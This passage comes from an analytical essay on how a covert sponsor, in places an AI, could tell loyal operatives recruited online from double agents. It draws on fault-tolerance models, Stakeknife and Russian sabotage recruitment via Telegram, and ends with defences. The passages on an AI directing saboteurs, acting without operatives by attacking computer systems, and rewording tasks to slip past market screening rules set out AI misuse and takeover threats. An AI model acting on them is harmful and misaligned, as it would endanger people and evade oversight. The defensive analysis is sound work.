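An AI could read far more than a human handler. The recruiter who spoke to Vot Tak's reporter complained of working 18 hours and receiving 100 to 150 messages a day. An AI could read that many in minutes and compare each one with everything operatives had sent before.

This might have helped in the Netherlands, where SOE already had the evidence that Lauwers was a prisoner but did not put it together. An AI might also be less inclined than an Abwehr officer to defend an agent to protect a career, although the experiments show that language models have biases of their own.

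Reading more reports helps most against careless opponents, who reuse text or contradict themselves, and against fabricators, who can't keep their details consistent with events. It doesn't change the one-half limit. A sponsor with 1,000 operatives could compare all 499,500 pairs, but if 500 operatives were corrupt and well coordinated, the comparisons would fit two opposite accounts of the truth equally well.

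The AI's second possible advantage is evidence that does not come from its operatives, such as public records or its own instruments. Several results support the value of such evidence. Traganitis and Giannakis found that one worker already known to be honest could make a failing method work even when most of the others had become adversaries. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the number of items a manager must check personally need not grow with the number of raters. But that guarantee allows a few errors, and an opponent can choose where they occur.

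An AI sponsor would therefore probably be better than an overworked human handler at catching clumsy infiltrators. The results give much less reason to expect it to catch a double agent who reports truthfully until one lie matters.

### Whether the worst case exaggerates the danger

In the worst-case models, the sponsor's opponent chooses whom to corrupt, and its people coordinate perfectly and never make mistakes. Jin and colleagues think it may be too pessimistic to let corrupt members choose their positions and collude with unlimited computing power.

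The positions of the corrupted operatives can matter a great deal. In the ring of ten cells, an opponent can hide every honest operative by controlling the ten go-betweens and all nine members of one cell. If it turned 19 of the 100 operatives at random, its chance of getting one of these arrangements would be about one in 13 billion billion. Some other arrangements might also work, but most random ones would leave the sponsor much better off.

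Real infiltrators also take a lot of their handlers' time. Stakeknife, a British Army agent inside the Irish Republican Army (IRA), met his handlers about once every seven or eight days for more than a decade, according to Belfast Media's *Key findings of Operation Kenova Report relating to Stakeknife*. Few intelligence services could meet hundreds of agents that often.

A sponsor's opponents do not always act as one party, either. Kolozsi (2026), in *Véres tűzpárbajt vívtak egymással Kijevben a két legerősebb ukrán titkosszolgálat fegyveresei*, reported a gunfight in Kyiv between armed men from two Ukrainian secret services, HUR and the SBU. It may have started over the alleged abduction of a Russian Volunteer Corps commander. Infiltrators from rival services might easily contradict or expose each other. Jin and colleagues also describe work by Mukwembi and Mukwembi, who assume that corrupt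 members always vouch for one another out of self-interest. Under that assumption, a simple and fast method can determine whether one member is corrupt in many networks, and then use that result to classify everyone else.

These are good reasons not to treat the formal limits as forecasts. A sponsor nobody is looking for might have six loyal operatives out of seven and receive good reports for years.

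The objection is weaker when the sponsor asks whether someone has completed a task. A police officer, a journalist and a fraudster might all falsely answer "yes" without coordinating, because that answer keeps the recruiter interested or brings the payment. A recruit who has second thoughts may do the same. Memorial, the Russian human rights organisation, describes the case of Valeria Zotova, who had agreed to set fire to a local government building for $2,000. Just before the attack, she decided not to start the fire and to pretend that she had. The companion who had encouraged her was working with the FSB, Russia's security service, which had organised the plot.

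### How the number of corrupt operatives can grow

The models usually fix f, the maximum number of corrupt participants, in advance. In a real network, operatives can change sides after the sponsor has stopped worrying about them, so a worst case calculated from last year's f may be too optimistic this year.

Suppose a sponsor starts with seven loyal operatives, each with a 3% chance per month of coming under the authorities' control. The chance that the authorities control a majority is about 1 in 38,000 after one month, 13% after a year and 54% after two years. If the turned operatives keep telling the truth, their reports will look the same throughout.

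This calculation assumes that the authorities turn each operative independently of the others. In practice one arrest often leads to another, as it did when the Germans used captured Dutch operatives to find six more people in less than two weeks. A network can therefore go from mostly loyal to mostly doubled much faster than its average rate of losses suggests.

The sponsor may also unknowingly help its opponents by relying most on operatives with the best records or by dropping those who disagree with the majority. The models show how each mistake can happen, but not how quickly a particular network would decay.

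Neither objection applies to every sponsor. The worst-case limits probably exaggerate the danger to a small operation that has attracted no attention. They are more accurate, and may even understate the danger, once a capable state has noticed the network and has time to work against it.

### What follows for defenders

Defenders can raise the corrupt share of a recruiting channel without hiring many new officers if they persuade potential recruits to report being approached. The Irish Times' *How Russia recruits Ukrainians to attack their own country* (2025) reports that the SBU has a scheme for this called "Burn an FSB agent". Suppose a channel has 200 genuine applicants and 50 undercover officers. If a sponsor hires seven at random, there is about a 3% chance that most of them are officers. If 100 of the genuine applicants report the recruiter and officers take over their accounts, that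 chance rises to about 71%.

Publicity can also hurt a sponsor who has few infiltrators. A majority vote is useful only if the sponsor has a believable upper limit on the number of liars, and a public case like Kapustin's gives other sponsors a reason to doubt their own videos, even if most are genuine.

But controlling most of the operatives is not enough to prevent harm. The authorities can mislead a sponsor that trusts the majority by controlling four of its seven operatives, but they may need to control or arrest all seven to prevent an attack. If the authorities control 60% of a large pool, and a sponsor picks three people from it at random and sends them separately to do the same damage, the chance that the authorities control all three is only about 22%.

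Vot Tak's findings show that a channel can be easy to infiltrate and still do harm. Between the start of 2026 and 1 June, Ukrainian courts issued 25 convictions for sabotage, and in 19 of those cases the defendants had been recruited through Telegram, according to court documents. The damage is done even if the recruit is never paid. The Irish Times describes a 17-year-old who burned a car after being promised about $200 and never received the money.

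A would-be sponsor may also act without operatives. InsideHook's *The Terrifying World of Dark Web Assassins* recounts how Amy Allwine's husband tried to hire a killer online, then murdered her himself. A false report of success may delay a sponsor, but one who discovers the fraud can try something else. An AI might have options that require no operatives, such as attacking a computer system.

Authorities may also fail to stop a crime that their infiltrator knows about. Stakeknife helped the IRA abduct and interrogate people it suspected of being British agents, so the IRA was using one British agent to look for others. Newsday (2025) reported that Operation Kenova, the police investigation into the case, found more than 3,500 intelligence reports from him and concluded that the authorities often seemed to put his protection ahead of people whom the IRA harmed or killed. JURIST's *UK top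 spy in IRA probably cost more lives than he saved* (2024) reports that the authorities knew of many imminent murders and failed to protect the victims. Acting on a warning can reveal who gave it, so an infiltrator may go undetected by the sponsor because nobody used their warnings.

Defenders, like the sponsor, rely on people whose loyalty they cannot observe. In September 2026 the SBU accused Stepan Kaplunov, deputy commander of Kapustin's unit, of working with Russian security services on an assassination plot. He says he confessed under torture, according to Meduza's *Ukraine’s SBU accuses Russian Volunteer Corps deputy commander Stepan Kaplunov* (2026). A confession obtained that way would be poor evidence of which side he was on.

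Infiltration can also create crimes that would not otherwise have happened. The Insider's *Setup artists* describes how Russian agents recruited two acquaintances of Ilya Baburin, built a mock military enlistment office, set it on fire and filmed it. A court sentenced Baburin to 25 years in prison for planning an arson attack. A security service that controls a suspect's friends and the evidence can deceive a court as thoroughly as it can a sponsor.

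Some defences don't require anyone to win a sponsor's trust. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that task markets should show workers whether a listing came through an interface for software, and should require a human to approve risky listings. After studying 303 listings, they also wrote seven simple screening rules, such as looking for requests to create accounts. The rules flagged 52 of those listings, and only one of the 52 was harmless. They would probably do worse on listings that weren't used to write them, and a careful requester could reword a task to avoid them. A worker who sees only one harmless-looking part of a plan may also have nothing suspicious to report.
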